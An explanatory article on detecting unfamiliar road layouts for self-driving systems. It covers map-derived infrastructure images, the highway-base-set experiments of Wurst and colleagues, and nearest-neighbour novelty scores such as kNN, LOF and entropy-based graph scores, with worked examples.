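# Out-of-distribution detection for autonomous driving: recognising unfamiliar road layouts from images

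## What it means for a road to be unfamiliar to a self-driving system

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data used to train or test a machine-learning system. In automated driving, the unfamiliar input may be an object, bad weather or the road itself. One way to detect an unfamiliar road is to compute a score from an image of it, with higher scores for roads that differ more from the known ones.

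Suppose a manufacturer develops a driving system on German highways, and the car then turns into a living street in a town. This road type, the *verkehrsberuhigter Bereich* of German traffic law, begins at traffic sign 325.1. Drivers must keep to walking pace, which Stadt Rheine, a municipal administration, puts at 7 km/h and Stadt Dortmund at no more than 10. Pedestrians may use the full width of the street, children may play anywhere on it, and drivers may park only in marked spaces. Landkreis Potsdam-Mittelmark, a district authority, adds in *verkehrsberuhigter Bereich* that the street should be one shared surface with neither carriageway nor pavement. A street built that way lacks the parallel lanes, lane lines and slip roads that give a highway most of its shape. Not every living street is built that way. Schneider, in a thesis at the University of Wuppertal, notes that no uniform design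 rules exist for these streets, although the sign dates from 1980. The legal type therefore does not determine what the street looks like, and some living streets probably resemble ordinary residential streets.

A road layout is the fixed geometry of lanes, markings, junctions, merges and roundabouts. To detect an unfamiliar layout, an algorithm compares a new image with a base set, which contains the images that count as already known. It computes a novelty score (called an "outlier score" in some papers) that increases as the new image becomes less similar to the base set. Images that score above a threshold are classified as novel, and those below it as known. The base set stands in for the data on which a system was trained or tested, and out-of-distribution (OOD) means unlike those data. Whether a layout counts as novel therefore depends on the choice of base set. For example, a living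 street is novel relative to a base set of highway images, but not relative to one collected in a residential district.

The central experiments on road layouts come from Wurst, Flores Fernández and colleagues (2020). In *An Entropy Based Outlier Score and its Application to Novelty Detection*, they took highways as the base set and scored rural roads, city streets and living streets against it. They used infrastructure images, which are top-down pictures of the road layout drawn from map data rather than taken by a camera, without vehicles, weather or buildings.

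### Outside the design, unlike the data, or beyond perception

An "unfamiliar" road can mean one that the designers never intended the system to drive on, one that is unlike the training data, or one where the system's perception will fail. People often confuse these meanings, which matters because each requires different evidence.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, including road types, in which it is designed to operate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) treat the ODD as the product of two documents, a description of the environment and a description of the system. They write that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the ODD. A living street is outside the ODD of a highway-only system because the designers decided so. Establishing this requires no statistics,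 and a good map with road types may be enough to check whether a road is in the ODD.

An image can be inside the ODD and still be unlike the training data, as Hodge and colleagues show with a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but if only a few training images contain that sign, the model may never learn it. The model can also fail to recognise a sign within the region it is supposed to cover because of how its developers tuned the training. A novelty score computed from the input has a fair chance of flagging the rare sign, but very little chance of flagging the badly learned one, because that image is not unusual compared with the training data.

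Roads show the same mismatch between the ODD and the data. Wurst and colleagues built a base set from the A9 highway between Munich and Ingolstadt, then scored images along a route that continued on the highway and went on into the city. One highway image got a high novelty score because an extra lane joined the northbound side there. For a highway-only system, that spot is inside the ODD but unlike the data. The experiment included no perception system, so it does not show whether perception would fail there, and a lane detector may well cope with one more lane of a kind it has met before. The first stretch after the highway, which has two lanes on each side and a separation between the directions, scored closer to the known images than the rest of the city did, although a highway-only ODD would exclude it.

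Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that engineers should judge a safety monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions, not by how well it detects out-of-distribution (OOD) data, because some OOD data are harmless and some in-distribution data are dangerous. This seems right for a component meant to protect a moving car, but it is less persuasive as a general case against novelty scores. Counting wrong predictions requires labels, which a novelty score does not need, and an engineer looking for untested roads wants to detect novelty whether or not the predictions are wrong.

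### A strange road, a strange object, a strange light

Most benchmarks for "out-of-distribution" detection in driving test whether a system can find an unknown object on a familiar kind of road, not whether it can recognise an unfamiliar road. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) review this work in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*. The algorithm scores every pixel and should mark objects in the vehicle's path, such as lost cargo or an animal, that belong to none of the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled street images. One of the two benchmarks they use, a version of LostAndFound, has 1,043 test images with 1,709 such objects. It keeps the lighting, camera settings and geographic location of Cityscapes so that the object is the only novelty. The other, the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, has 327 images and includes night and snow, but the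 task is still to find the obstacle.

A living street can be unfamiliar without containing any unknown object. The paving, parked cars and pedestrians can each belong to a class the model has learned, while the scene as a whole resembles nothing in the base set. One score for the entire image suits this case better than a score for each pixel. A good result on lost cargo does not show that a method will also do well on road layouts.

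Weather and light are a third source of unfamiliarity. A model trained on daytime images and then used at night undergoes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs *p(x)* changes while *p(y|x)*, the probability of a label given an input, stays the same. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian. The same is true of a pedestrian in a living street, so this definition alone does not distinguish night from a new road layout. The practical difference is in the remedies. Ferreira and colleagues note that noise reduction or a backup sensor can help with degraded images. They separate these from cases in which known objects have unusual attributes or stand in unusual relations to their surroundings, such as an overturned truck, where neither remedy works. An unfamiliar layout is more like the overturned truck, since cleaning the image does not change the road.

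Infrastructure images show no weather or light, so an A9 image is the same at noon and at midnight, and a high score can only come from the geometry in the image. For the same reason, the score cannot reflect darkness in which a camera might fail. A high score for a photograph may come from the road, rain on the lens or a cow in the scene.

### Choosing tests after a drive, or warning during one

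Engineers can use a novelty score after a drive to find stretches of the recorded route that no earlier test covers. During a drive, the score can also feed a runtime monitor, a component that checks whether another component can be trusted and triggers corrective action when it cannot.

Mistakes have different consequences in the two uses. When engineers use the method offline, at the desk, a false flag wastes some of their time and a missed road leaves a gap in the test catalogue, but the computation can run all night. In the car, a false flag may slow the vehicle for no reason, and a miss lets it continue where its perception may be unreliable. The system must also produce its answer before the car reaches the road. Wurst and colleagues built their method for use at the desk. A high score in their experiments marks a place worth testing, but further evidence would be needed to show that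 a car should slow down there.

The desk use exists because driving alone is a slow way to prove that a car is safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation published in 2016, did the arithmetic. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *F* is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is no higher than *F*, a tester therefore needs

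*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*)

miles without a single fatal failure. At 95% confidence and the human rate, *n* comes to 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

That is the lower bound, which assumes the car kills no one during the test. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the car is 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion, the figure Wurst and colleagues cite as their reason for looking beyond road mileage. Even then, the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance would require more than 11 billion miles, or about five centuries of driving for the same 100 cars.

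Fleets have since grown a great deal. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By the 2016 arithmetic, 161 million miles are enough to show a 20% improvement on the human rate of reported injuries. Improvements in the death rate remain harder to show. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that the calculation considers only a car's accident-free miles, when in reality nobody would build one without good prior grounds for confidence, to which the miles then add. It concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

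For unfamiliar roads, the formula's more serious weakness is that it treats every mile as equal. Another million miles on the A9 would raise *n* by a million without giving the tester any information about living streets. Scenario-based testing, one of the alternatives that Kalra and Paddock list, tests the car on a catalogue of representative situations instead of accumulating miles. Engineers design these situations by hand, derive them from simulation or extract them from real driving. The test is limited by what the catalogue covers, and Wurst and colleagues intended the novelty score to help find what is missing. They treat the road layout as a case study, since it is one layer of a scenario to which layers for other vehicles and their movements could be added.

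### Measuring whether the score works

Two figures recur in the experiments, and a small invented example is enough to define both. Five images are known and two are novel, with these novelty scores:

| Image | Status | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, straight | known | 0.1 |
| Highway, slight bend | known | 0.2 |
| Highway, three lanes | known | 0.3 |
| Highway, exit | known | 0.4 |
| Highway, added lane | known | 0.7 |
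| City road, two lanes each way | novel | 0.6 |
| Living street | novel | 0.9 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known one. Two novel and five known images make ten pairs. The living street outscores all five highways and the city road outscores four of them, so the AUC is 9/10, or 0.9. A tie would count as half. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

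A working system needs a threshold, which the AUC does not take into account. FPR95 is the share of novel images accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known images. With only five known images, that means accepting all five, so every image scoring up to 0.7 is accepted, including the city road. The city road is one of two novel images, so FPR95 is 50%, even though the same scores gave a respectable AUC of 0.9.

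The highway with the added lane is the main reason both figures are poor. It is labelled "known" because it is a highway, but its layout may be new, in which case the error is in the label rather than the score. Any test that uses road type to decide what counts as new has this flaw.

FPR stands for "false positive rate", and papers differ on which class they call positive. In the definition above, the known images are the positive class, so a false positive is a novel road classified as known. Shoeb and colleagues treat the OOD class as positive. They set the threshold to catch at least 95% of the novel pixels, and their FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged as novel. On the seven images in the table, their rule would put the threshold just below 0.6 to catch both novel roads. It would also flag one of the five known images, so FPR95 would be 20% instead of 50%. The AUC is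 0.9 under either convention, as long as the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels. FPR95 values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same positive class.

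## The highway experiment: road images made from map data

A novelty score can only reflect what is in the image, so the way Wurst and colleagues made their images limits what their experiment can show. They made all of them from OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers edit. They chose positions in and around the Bavarian city of Ingolstadt and used software to draw the road at each one.

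### From a point on the map to an image

OpenStreetMap represents a road as an ordered list of points, called nodes, that trace its shape. Wurst and colleagues used nodes as the centres of their images. They extracted them through the Overpass API, an interface for querying the map, in five classes:

| Class | Search area | Selected by | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Upper Bavaria | A9, A92, A93 and A99 | 5,447 |
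| Rural road | Neuburg-Schrobenhausen district | limit of 70, 80, 90 or 100 km/h | 5,636 |
| City, 50 km/h | Ingolstadt | speed limit | 4,604 |
| City, 30 km/h | Ingolstadt | speed limit | 5,152 |
| Living street | Ingolstadt | road type | 1,146 |

The total is 21,985 images, only about 5% of which show living streets. The paper labels living streets "City 5", for 5 km/h, although the search used road type, not speed limit.

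For each node, the researchers downloaded the map of a 100 m by 100 m box centred on the node. OpenStreetMap describes roads too coarsely to draw individual lanes from it directly, so they converted the map into OpenDRIVE with netconvert, a program in the traffic simulator SUMO. OpenDRIVE is a file format for road networks that includes the geometry of roads, lanes and road marks (ASAM, 2026). The researchers then discarded the lanes that cars cannot use, such as cycle lanes, pavements, restricted lanes and rails. They wrote a MATLAB tool to draw the rest as an image of 64 by 64 pixels, with grey lanes and white markings on a black background.

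Each box is centred on a node, and mappers need more nodes to trace a bend than a straight stretch, so bends are probably over-represented. The 5,447 highway images also amount to a smaller number of independent examples, because some show the same road. Nodes can lie much closer together than 100 m, in which case neighbouring boxes overlap. OpenStreetMap stores the two directions of a divided road as parallel lines, each with its own nodes, so the same stretch of highway can enter the base set once for each direction.

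For the drive from the A9 into Ingolstadt, Wurst and colleagues rotated every image so that the driving direction, calculated from the current node and the next one, pointed upwards. They describe this as a change from the five-class data. Without the rotation, images of identical straight highways heading north and east would share few lane pixels. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would then classify a familiar layout as new if the base set had no examples with a similar heading.

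### One new image at a time

The highway images form the base set, as if a developer had recorded only highways and then begun to drive elsewhere. The same group's next paper, *Novelty Detection and Analysis of Traffic Scenario Infrastructures in the Latent Space* (Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), reused the highway images as known and the rural and city images as novel.

In the 2020 experiment, the researchers tested each of the 16,538 other images separately. They added the image to the 5,447 highway images, computed the novelty scores and found the share of highway images that scored lower than it. This share is the AUC when there is only one novel image. For example, an image of a living street that scores higher than 5,175 of the highway images gets an AUC of 0.95. The researchers then averaged the AUCs within each class. They repeated the whole procedure for six settings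 of the number of neighbours, which is how many similar images the score takes into account.

The scoring algorithm receives no class labels. The labels are used only to choose the images in the base set and to evaluate the algorithm's output. Choosing the base set requires only a record of where the test cars have been, which a developer has anyway. The classes stand in for "known" and "unknown", and Wurst and colleagues stress that telling highways from other roads is not the goal.

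Wurst and colleagues test the images one at a time because their score is local, meaning that it rates an image by how well it fits in among the images most similar to it. A living street added on its own has only highways for neighbours. If all 1,146 living streets were added at once, the neighbours of a given living street might all be other living streets, since the experiment uses at most 100 neighbours. The image would then fit in as well as a highway does among highways, and its score would be low. They acknowledge that the method will not detect large groups of outliers, "since they form a neighborhood".

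This protocol suits an engineer who compares new recordings with a fixed collection. It does not test whether the method could find the unusual roads in an unsorted archive that already contains a thousand living streets. A drive through a new residential district produces many similar images in a row, so engineers should score each of them against the old base set before adding any. Once they have added enough, the whole district will count as known, which is correct if they have tested the system there but misleading if they have only recorded the streets.

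### What survives at 1.6 metres per pixel

At 64 pixels per 100 m, each pixel covers about 1.6 m by 1.6 m of ground. According to the documentation of SMARTS, a driving simulator that can read SUMO maps, SUMO's default lane width is 3.2 m. A lane of that width is about two pixels wide, and a three-lane carriageway is about six. The images can therefore still show the number of lanes and a gap of a few metres between carriageways.

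Differences in lane width mostly don't show in the image. SMARTS puts American highway lanes at about 3.7 m, and the half-metre difference from the default is a third of a pixel. A painted line 15 cm wide covers a tenth of a pixel, so the plotting tool has to draw it wider than it really is for it to stay white in the image. In ASAM's *11.8 Road markings*, a marking has a type, such as solid or broken, and a width. An image at this scale can preserve the type if the dashes and gaps are several metres long, but it can't preserve the width.

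A little geometry shows which bends remain visible. If a road with a bend of radius *R* crosses the box over a length *L*, its middle lies off the straight line between its ends by about

*s* = *L*² / (8*R*).

With *L* = 100 m and *R* = 800 m, *s* is 1.56 m, or one pixel. Bends gentler than this look almost straight, and fast roads have many of them. Tighter shapes are clearer. A roundabout 30 m across spans 19 pixels, enough to show the ring and the roads that join it. A large highway interchange does not fit into 100 m, so the image of a node inside it shows only a fragment, such as two diverging lanes.

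### What the converter fills in

Some details in the images come from software defaults rather than the map. Where OpenStreetMap gives no number of lanes for a road, netconvert uses a default for that type of road. An example file from SUMO sets defaults of two lanes in each direction for a motorway and one for a residential street. According to *OpenStreetMap*, SUMO's documentation page on importing these maps, the developers chose the default values ad hoc and have not yet verified them.

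This may make the experiment partly circular. If a road has no lane entry, its type determines the number of lanes in its image, and the living streets were selected by type. Such an image would look different from a highway partly because the road has a different type label in the map. Wurst and colleagues do not report how many of their roads lacked the entry. Most major highways probably have it, while small residential streets may often lack it, though one lane each way is a sensible guess for them.

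Merging lanes are a more serious concern. OpenStreetMap often lacks the extra lanes where cars join or leave a highway, and netconvert has an option that adds them where they seem likely. According to SUMO's *Export*, a new road begins wherever the number of lanes changes, so an extra lane starts at full width instead of widening gradually. On the A9 drive, the highway images with high novelty scores were the one with the added lane and others with unusual merging or leaving lanes. Those scores may reflect real differences in layout, but an omission in the map or an abrupt join in the conversion could also raise them. It is worth checking an aerial photograph before adding such a place to the test catalogue.

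Inside junctions, netconvert by default infers which lane leads to which and takes only the turning restrictions from the map. *Topology-Preserving Simplification of OpenStreetMap Network Data for Large-scale Simulation in SUMO*, a paper on automating this conversion, reports that missing information, excessive detail and wrong road types often cause problems for converters. It is hard to tell how much these problems affected the 2020 images, because the researchers name the program but not its settings, and the documentation describes a later version.

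### What the images leave out

The images do not show height. SUMO's import of elevation data is still labelled experimental, and a top-down image in three colours could not represent it anyway. A road that crosses a highway on a bridge therefore appears as one grey band across another, much like a junction without turning lanes. A crest that hides the road ahead from a driver does not appear at all.

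The images also don't show differences in road surface. Under ASAM's *11.7 Additional lane properties*, an OpenDRIVE file can store a lane's material, friction and roughness, but the plotting tool paints every lane the same grey, so cobblestones and fresh asphalt look identical.

The images show no signs or traffic lights. The researchers separated the two city classes by speed limit, which is not part of the road geometry. Two streets with the same shape therefore give the same image, even if one has a limit of 50 km/h and the other 30. No score computed from the image could tell them apart, nor should it in a test of road layouts.

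Living streets lose the most detail when drawn from map data. The images omit the paving, the marked parking spaces and the pedestrians, and the plotting tool draws the shared surface as ordinary car lanes. Only the number of lanes, the tightness of the bends and the spacing of the junctions can still distinguish the image from that of a highway. A high score for a living street therefore means only that its map geometry is unusual among highways.

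The infrastructure image shows the road as it usually is, or as it was when someone last edited the map. Parked cars can reduce a two-lane street to one usable lane, but the map still shows both. Temporary roadworks that close a lane or move it sideways with yellow markings would appear in the image only if a volunteer had updated the map and the engineer had then downloaded it again.

A more detailed map would restore some of what is missing. *OpenDRIVE easily accessible in GIS* (Scholz, 2024), a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, lists cycle ways, vegetation strips, signs, poles and bollards among the contents of a high-definition map. The omissions are mostly acceptable for comparing fixed layouts offline, but in a moving car the absence of parked lorries might be the main problem.

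### Producing the image in a moving car

A car has no overhead camera, so to obtain an infrastructure image it would need either a stored map and its own position on that map, or a map it builds from its sensors as it drives.

With a stored map, engineers could draw the image and compute the score for every place in the road network in advance, so the car would only have to look up the score for its position. It could also look up places further along its route, which matters at speed because a 100 m box around the car reaches only 50 m ahead, and a car at 130 km/h covers that in 1.4 seconds. OpenStreetMap is free, but detailed maps are harder to obtain. According to OSGeo's *Improving interoperability between OpenDRIVE HD map data and GIS using GDAL*, a talk at a conference on mapping software, collecting OpenDRIVE data is demanding, and the car industry often pays specialist mapping firms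 to do it. As described above, a stored map also misses recent changes, such as roadworks that began yesterday.

A map built from sensors can include the roadworks. However, the sensors cannot detect the side street behind a house or the lane behind a lorry, so parts of the box would be empty or guessed. A more serious problem is that the car's perception system would produce the image used to check whether the road is unfamiliar to that same system. For example, a lane detector trained on highways might mistake the joints between paving stones for lane lines. The image would then look more like a highway than the street does, and the novelty score would be too low when a warning is needed.

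The new images must be made the same way as the base set. If the base set has SUMO's default lane widths and abrupt lane changes, while the car's map has measured widths and gradual tapers, even a stretch of the A9 could score as novel just because it is drawn differently. Engineers would have to redraw the known roads with the same source and software as the new ones before comparing them.

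## Novelty scores computed from nearest neighbours

Once engineers have drawn the known and new roads in the same way, they need a rule for scoring how much a new road differs from the known ones. All the scores that Wurst and colleagues tested are computed from the *k* images most similar to a given one, called its nearest neighbours, but each score uses a different calculation.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

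A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers. One way to measure the distance between two images is to subtract them pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The simplest novelty score, kNN, is the distance from the new image to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the base set. A variant called kNNW adds up the distances to all *k* nearest neighbours.

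The value of *k* determines how many similar images the base set must contain before a layout counts as known. With *k* = 1, one earlier image of a roundabout is enough to give a nearly identical roundabout a low score. With *k* = 15, the base set needs fifteen such images, although all fifteen could be overlapping images of the same roundabout.

Engineers can set a threshold for this score without any novel examples. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives a procedure, which it applies to features from a neural network instead of pixels. The user decides what share *α* of the *n* known items may be flagged by mistake, computes each known item's *k*-th-neighbour distance and sorts the distances from smallest to largest. The threshold is the distance at position *n*(1 − *α*). With 5,447 highway images and *α* = 5%, the threshold is roughly the 5,175th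 smallest distance.

Distances between lists of 4,096 numbers may not mean much. Schubert and Gertz (2017) explain in *Intrinsic t-Stochastic Neighbor Embedding for Visualization and Outlier Detection* that in data with very many independent dimensions, the nearest and farthest points are almost equally far away. They add that the number of pixels can be a poor guide to this problem, because pixels in real images depend on one another. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels but an average intrinsic dimensionality of only 6.1. Road drawings in three colours probably also vary in far fewer than 4,096 ways.

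Pixel distances are also sensitive to small shifts. If the same highway appears two pixels further to the left in a second image, its thin white markings no longer overlap with those in the first, and the distance grows although the layout is the same. This is one reason to compute the same scores on learned features, which the next section covers.

### Comparing densities: the Local Outlier Factor

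The kNN score uses the same distance scale for the whole base set, which causes problems when some known images are much more alike than others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with 502 points on a plane. A loose cluster contains 400 of them, a tight cluster contains 100, and two points lie outside both. One of these two is just beyond the edge of the tight cluster, closer to it than the loose points are to one another. Any distance threshold that flags this point also flags many points in the loose cluster.

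In a set of highway images, straight stretches with the same heading may well look almost identical, while exits vary a great deal. A straight stretch with an odd extra lane could then be closer to its nearest neighbours than an ordinary exit is to its own, so kNN would rank the ordinary exit as more novel.

The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density of images around a point with the density around its neighbours:

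1. For every image *o*, find its *k*-distance, the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour.
2. For an image *p* and each of its neighbours *o*, compute the reachability distance, which is the larger of *d*(*p*, *o*) and the *k*-distance of *o*. This smooths out random differences between very small distances.
3. Average these reachability distances and take the inverse. The result is the local reachability density, lrd(*p*).
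4. Divide the density of each neighbour by the density of *p*, and average the ratios:

LOF(*p*) = average of lrd(*o*) / lrd(*p*) over the *k* neighbours *o*.

Suppose the average reachability distance is 6 for a new image and 2 for each of its neighbours. The densities are 1/6 and 1/2, so the LOF is 3. If the neighbours also had an average of 6, the LOF would be 1, although the new image would be just as far from them as before. Breunig and colleagues prove that the LOF is close to 1 for any point deep inside an evenly spaced cluster.

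They also tried the score on 375 players in the German football league, using each player's position, number of games and average goals per game. The third-highest LOF, 1.67, belonged to Hans-Jörg Butt, a goalkeeper who took his team's penalties and scored seven goals in the 1998/99 season. Plenty of forwards scored more, but no other goalkeeper scored at all.

LOF can change erratically with *k*. Breunig and colleagues computed it for data with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. Points in the group of 10 were strong outliers for *k* between 10 and 35. Points in the group of 35 became outliers only at *k* = 45, and those in the largest group never did. For road images, the right *k* therefore depends on how many images of an unfamiliar layout are already in the base set. If a base set of highways accidentally contains 35 images of one housing estate, a small *k* makes the estate look normal.

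Breunig and colleagues recommend computing the LOF over a range of *k*, rather than for a single value, and ranking each point by its highest LOF. They advise starting the range at 10 or more, and found that starting between 10 and 20 worked well on most of their data. They advise ending it at the size of the largest group whose members could still count as outliers.

Identical images can break the calculation. If an image has at least *k* exact copies, all its reachability distances may be zero, which would make its density infinite. Breunig and colleagues assume there are no copies, but suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions if there are. Images of straight highway drawn at 1.6 metres per pixel could easily be identical, especially after the software rotates every image to the same heading.

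### Scores from a graph of neighbours

Another family of scores depends on which images have the new one as a neighbour. These relations can be drawn as arrows from every image to each of its *k* nearest neighbours. If a single living street is added to a base set of highways, all *k* of its arrows lead to highways, because the set contains nothing else. Few or no arrows lead back, because each highway has other highways that are closer. An older score, ODIN, counts the incoming arrows. The scores in the 2020 experiment also give each arrow a weight.

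Wurst and colleagues took most of their weights from UMAP, a technique that McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced in *UMAP* for compressing data with many dimensions into a few, for example to draw them as a map. UMAP first builds a graph of neighbours and then arranges the points. The novelty scores need only the graph. The similarity on the arrow from image *j* to image *i* is

*P*(*j*→*i*) = exp( −max(0, *d*(*j*, *i*) − *ρ*ⱼ) / *σ*ⱼ )

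if *i* is one of the *k* nearest neighbours of *j*, and 0 otherwise. Here *ρ*ⱼ is the distance from *j* to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always gets a similarity of 1. The scale *σ*ⱼ controls how quickly the similarity falls off for the others. The algorithm searches for the *σ*ⱼ that makes the outgoing similarities of *j* add up to log₂(*k*).

For example, suppose *k* = 4 and an image's neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The similarities have to add up to log₂(4) = 2. This requires a *σ* of about 1.64, which gives similarities of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. If the distances were 10, 20, 30 and 40, *σ* would be ten times as large and the similarities would be the same.

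Each image thus has its own scale, which corrects for differences in density much as LOF does. This also means that an image's outgoing similarities cannot show whether it is isolated. They add up to 2 even for a living street that is extremely far from every highway, so the scores have to use the incoming similarities.

Identical images also cause a problem here, because every neighbour that ties for nearest contributes exactly 1 to the sum. With *k* = 15 the target is about 3.9, so four exact copies exceed it and no value of *σ* satisfies the rule. The software then needs a fallback value for *σ*.

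**KNNSOS.** Schubert and Gertz introduced this score, a faster version of an earlier one called Stochastic Outlier Selection. It uses weights from Barnes-Hut-SNE, another technique for drawing maps of data, in which similarity follows a bell curve and the outgoing weights *w*(*j*→*i*) of each image add up to 1. The width of the bell curve depends on a setting called perplexity, roughly the effective number of neighbours, which Schubert and Gertz set to *k*/3. The score multiplies over all other images *j*:

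KNNSOS(*i*) = ∏ (1 − *w*(*j*→*i*)).

If *w*(*j*→*i*) is the probability that *j* links to *i*, the product is the probability that nothing links to *i*. An image without incoming arrows therefore scores 1, but ordinary images do not score 0. Schubert and Gertz consider a group in which every point has *h* equally distant neighbours and gives each of them a weight of 1/*h*. Each point then scores (1 − 1/*h*)^*h*, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as *h* grows. The raw score is therefore not the probability that a road is novel.

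**USOS** uses the same formula with UMAP similarities. UMAP gives each image's nearest neighbour a similarity of 1, so the product would be 0 for any image that is nearest to some other image, however weak its other links. Wurst and colleagues avoid this by dividing all similarities by log₂(*k*), which also makes the outgoing weights add up to 1.

**The Local Entropy Factor.** Wurst and colleagues designed this score themselves. It measures how well an image fits in with its neighbours, which they call inlierness, so low values mean novel. An image fits in well if its incoming weights are large and if they come evenly from all its neighbours. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread, captures the second condition. The version for UMAP, called USLEF, is

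USLEF(*i*) = (*S* / *k*) × *H*, with *H* = −∑ *q*ⱼ log₂ *q*ⱼ.

*S* is the sum of the incoming weights *w*(*j*→*i*) from the *k* neighbours of image *i*, and *q*ⱼ = *w*(*j*→*i*) / *S* is the share that comes from neighbour *j*. *H* is 0 if all the weight comes from one neighbour and log₂(*k*) if all *k* contribute equally. USLEF reaches its maximum of 1 when the image is the nearest neighbour of each of its neighbours.

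The "S" stands for "sparse", because USLEF uses only the arrows that exist. The fuller version, ULEF, also applies the similarity formula to neighbours that do not have the image among their own *k* nearest. In both versions the lowest value is the most novel, so engineers have to reverse the ranking to compare them with the other scores. A high value identifies a very typical road, which is useful if the test catalogue needs a representative one.

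### A worked example with four neighbours

With *k* = 4, both USLEF and USOS divide each similarity by log₂(4) = 2. For simplicity, this example assumes that all incoming arrows come from the image's own four neighbours. In real data, arrows can also come from other images, which USOS counts and USLEF ignores.

| Incoming similarities | After division by 2 | USLEF (low = novel) | USOS (high = novel) |
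|---|---|---|---|
| four of 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| two of 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| one of 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| one of 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the weights add up to 2, and dividing by *k* gives 0.5. Four neighbours contribute equally, so the entropy is log₂(4) = 2, and USLEF is 0.5 × 2 = 1. USOS is (1 − 0.5)⁴ = 0.0625. In the second row, the weights add up to 0.4, and dividing by *k* gives 0.1. Two neighbours contribute equally, so the entropy is log₂(2) = 1, and USLEF is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. USOS is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

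The last two rows show a weakness of entropy. An image with a single incoming arrow gets a USLEF of 0 however strong the arrow is, because the entropy of one source is always 0. The image in the last row is the nearest neighbour of another image, yet it gets the same USLEF as the image above it. Their USOS scores differ, at 0.5 and 0.8.

Ties at 0 limit detection. If 10% of the highway images have a USLEF of 0, a living street that also has a USLEF of 0 cannot rank above them. A tie counts as half, so the living street's AUC is at most 0.95, even if nothing in the base set resembles it.

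ULEF mostly removes such ties by filling in the missing similarities. Suppose the image in the last row then has similarities of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its ULEF is 0.19. If the image with a single 0.4 gains three similarities of 0.01, its ULEF is 0.03, and the two are no longer tied.

### Results on 21 tabular datasets

Wurst and colleagues tested the scores on 21 public datasets unrelated to driving before applying them to roads. Each dataset is a table with labelled outliers, on subjects such as types of glass, heart disease and spam e-mail. The researchers added the outliers one at a time, so the glass data, for instance, with 205 normal items and nine outliers, gave nine separate tests.

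The AUC of each method was computed for every number of neighbours *k* from 3 to 100. LOF ranked first when methods were compared by their best AUC over these values. ULEF and USOS ranked first on average AUC, with USLEF close behind.

LOF's lead at the best *k* is small. Averaging the published values over the 21 datasets gives about 0.86 for LOF, 0.85 for ULEF and USOS, and 0.84 for plain kNN. LOF beats ULEF on eight datasets, loses on seven and ties on six. The methods differ much more on single datasets than in these averages. On Wilt, a dataset on diseased trees, KNNSOS reaches 0.84 and kNN 0.58. On the glass data, LOF reaches 0.92 and KNNSOS 0.79.

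The "best *k*" result also overstates what a tester could expect, because the researchers picked *k* separately for each outlier, after seeing which value gave that outlier the highest AUC. A tester with real recordings could not do this, because picking *k* by its AUC requires labels for the novel images, which the tester still has to find. The average over all *k* is closer to what a tester who has to guess *k* can expect, so it is the more useful summary here.

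The comparison could be fairer to LOF, however. It evaluates one *k* at a time, whereas Breunig and colleagues advise taking the maximum LOF score over a range of *k*. That procedure also works without labels and might remove some of the instability.

Schubert and Gertz are sceptical of rankings like this. They found no clear winner in their experiments, and write that for any method one can find data and parameters with which it performs best, or worst. They recommend combining several scores, including kNN and LOF. The results on roads partly support their view, since USOS did well on the tables but less well on the roads.

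### Results on road layouts

For the road images, Wurst and colleagues used *k* = 5, 15, 40, 60, 80 and 100, with highways as the base set. They plotted the average AUC of each class but did not tabulate it, so readers can rank the results but cannot get exact figures.

Detection improved steadily from rural roads through the two classes of city street to living streets, probably because rural roads look more like highways than city streets do. Some rural roads with low novelty scores may have nearly the same geometry as a highway in the base set, in which case the label is wrong rather than the score.

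ULEF and KNNSOS performed best overall, at about the same level. USOS was the weakest of the graph scores, but the differences between them were small. All the graph scores changed less with *k* than the older scores did. The plots include only one older score, LDOF, which divides the average distance from an image to its neighbours by the average distance among the neighbours. Wurst and colleagues chose it because it was the most stable of the older scores. They state that the graph scores beat the older ones in general, but the plots don't show how close LOF or plain kNN came.

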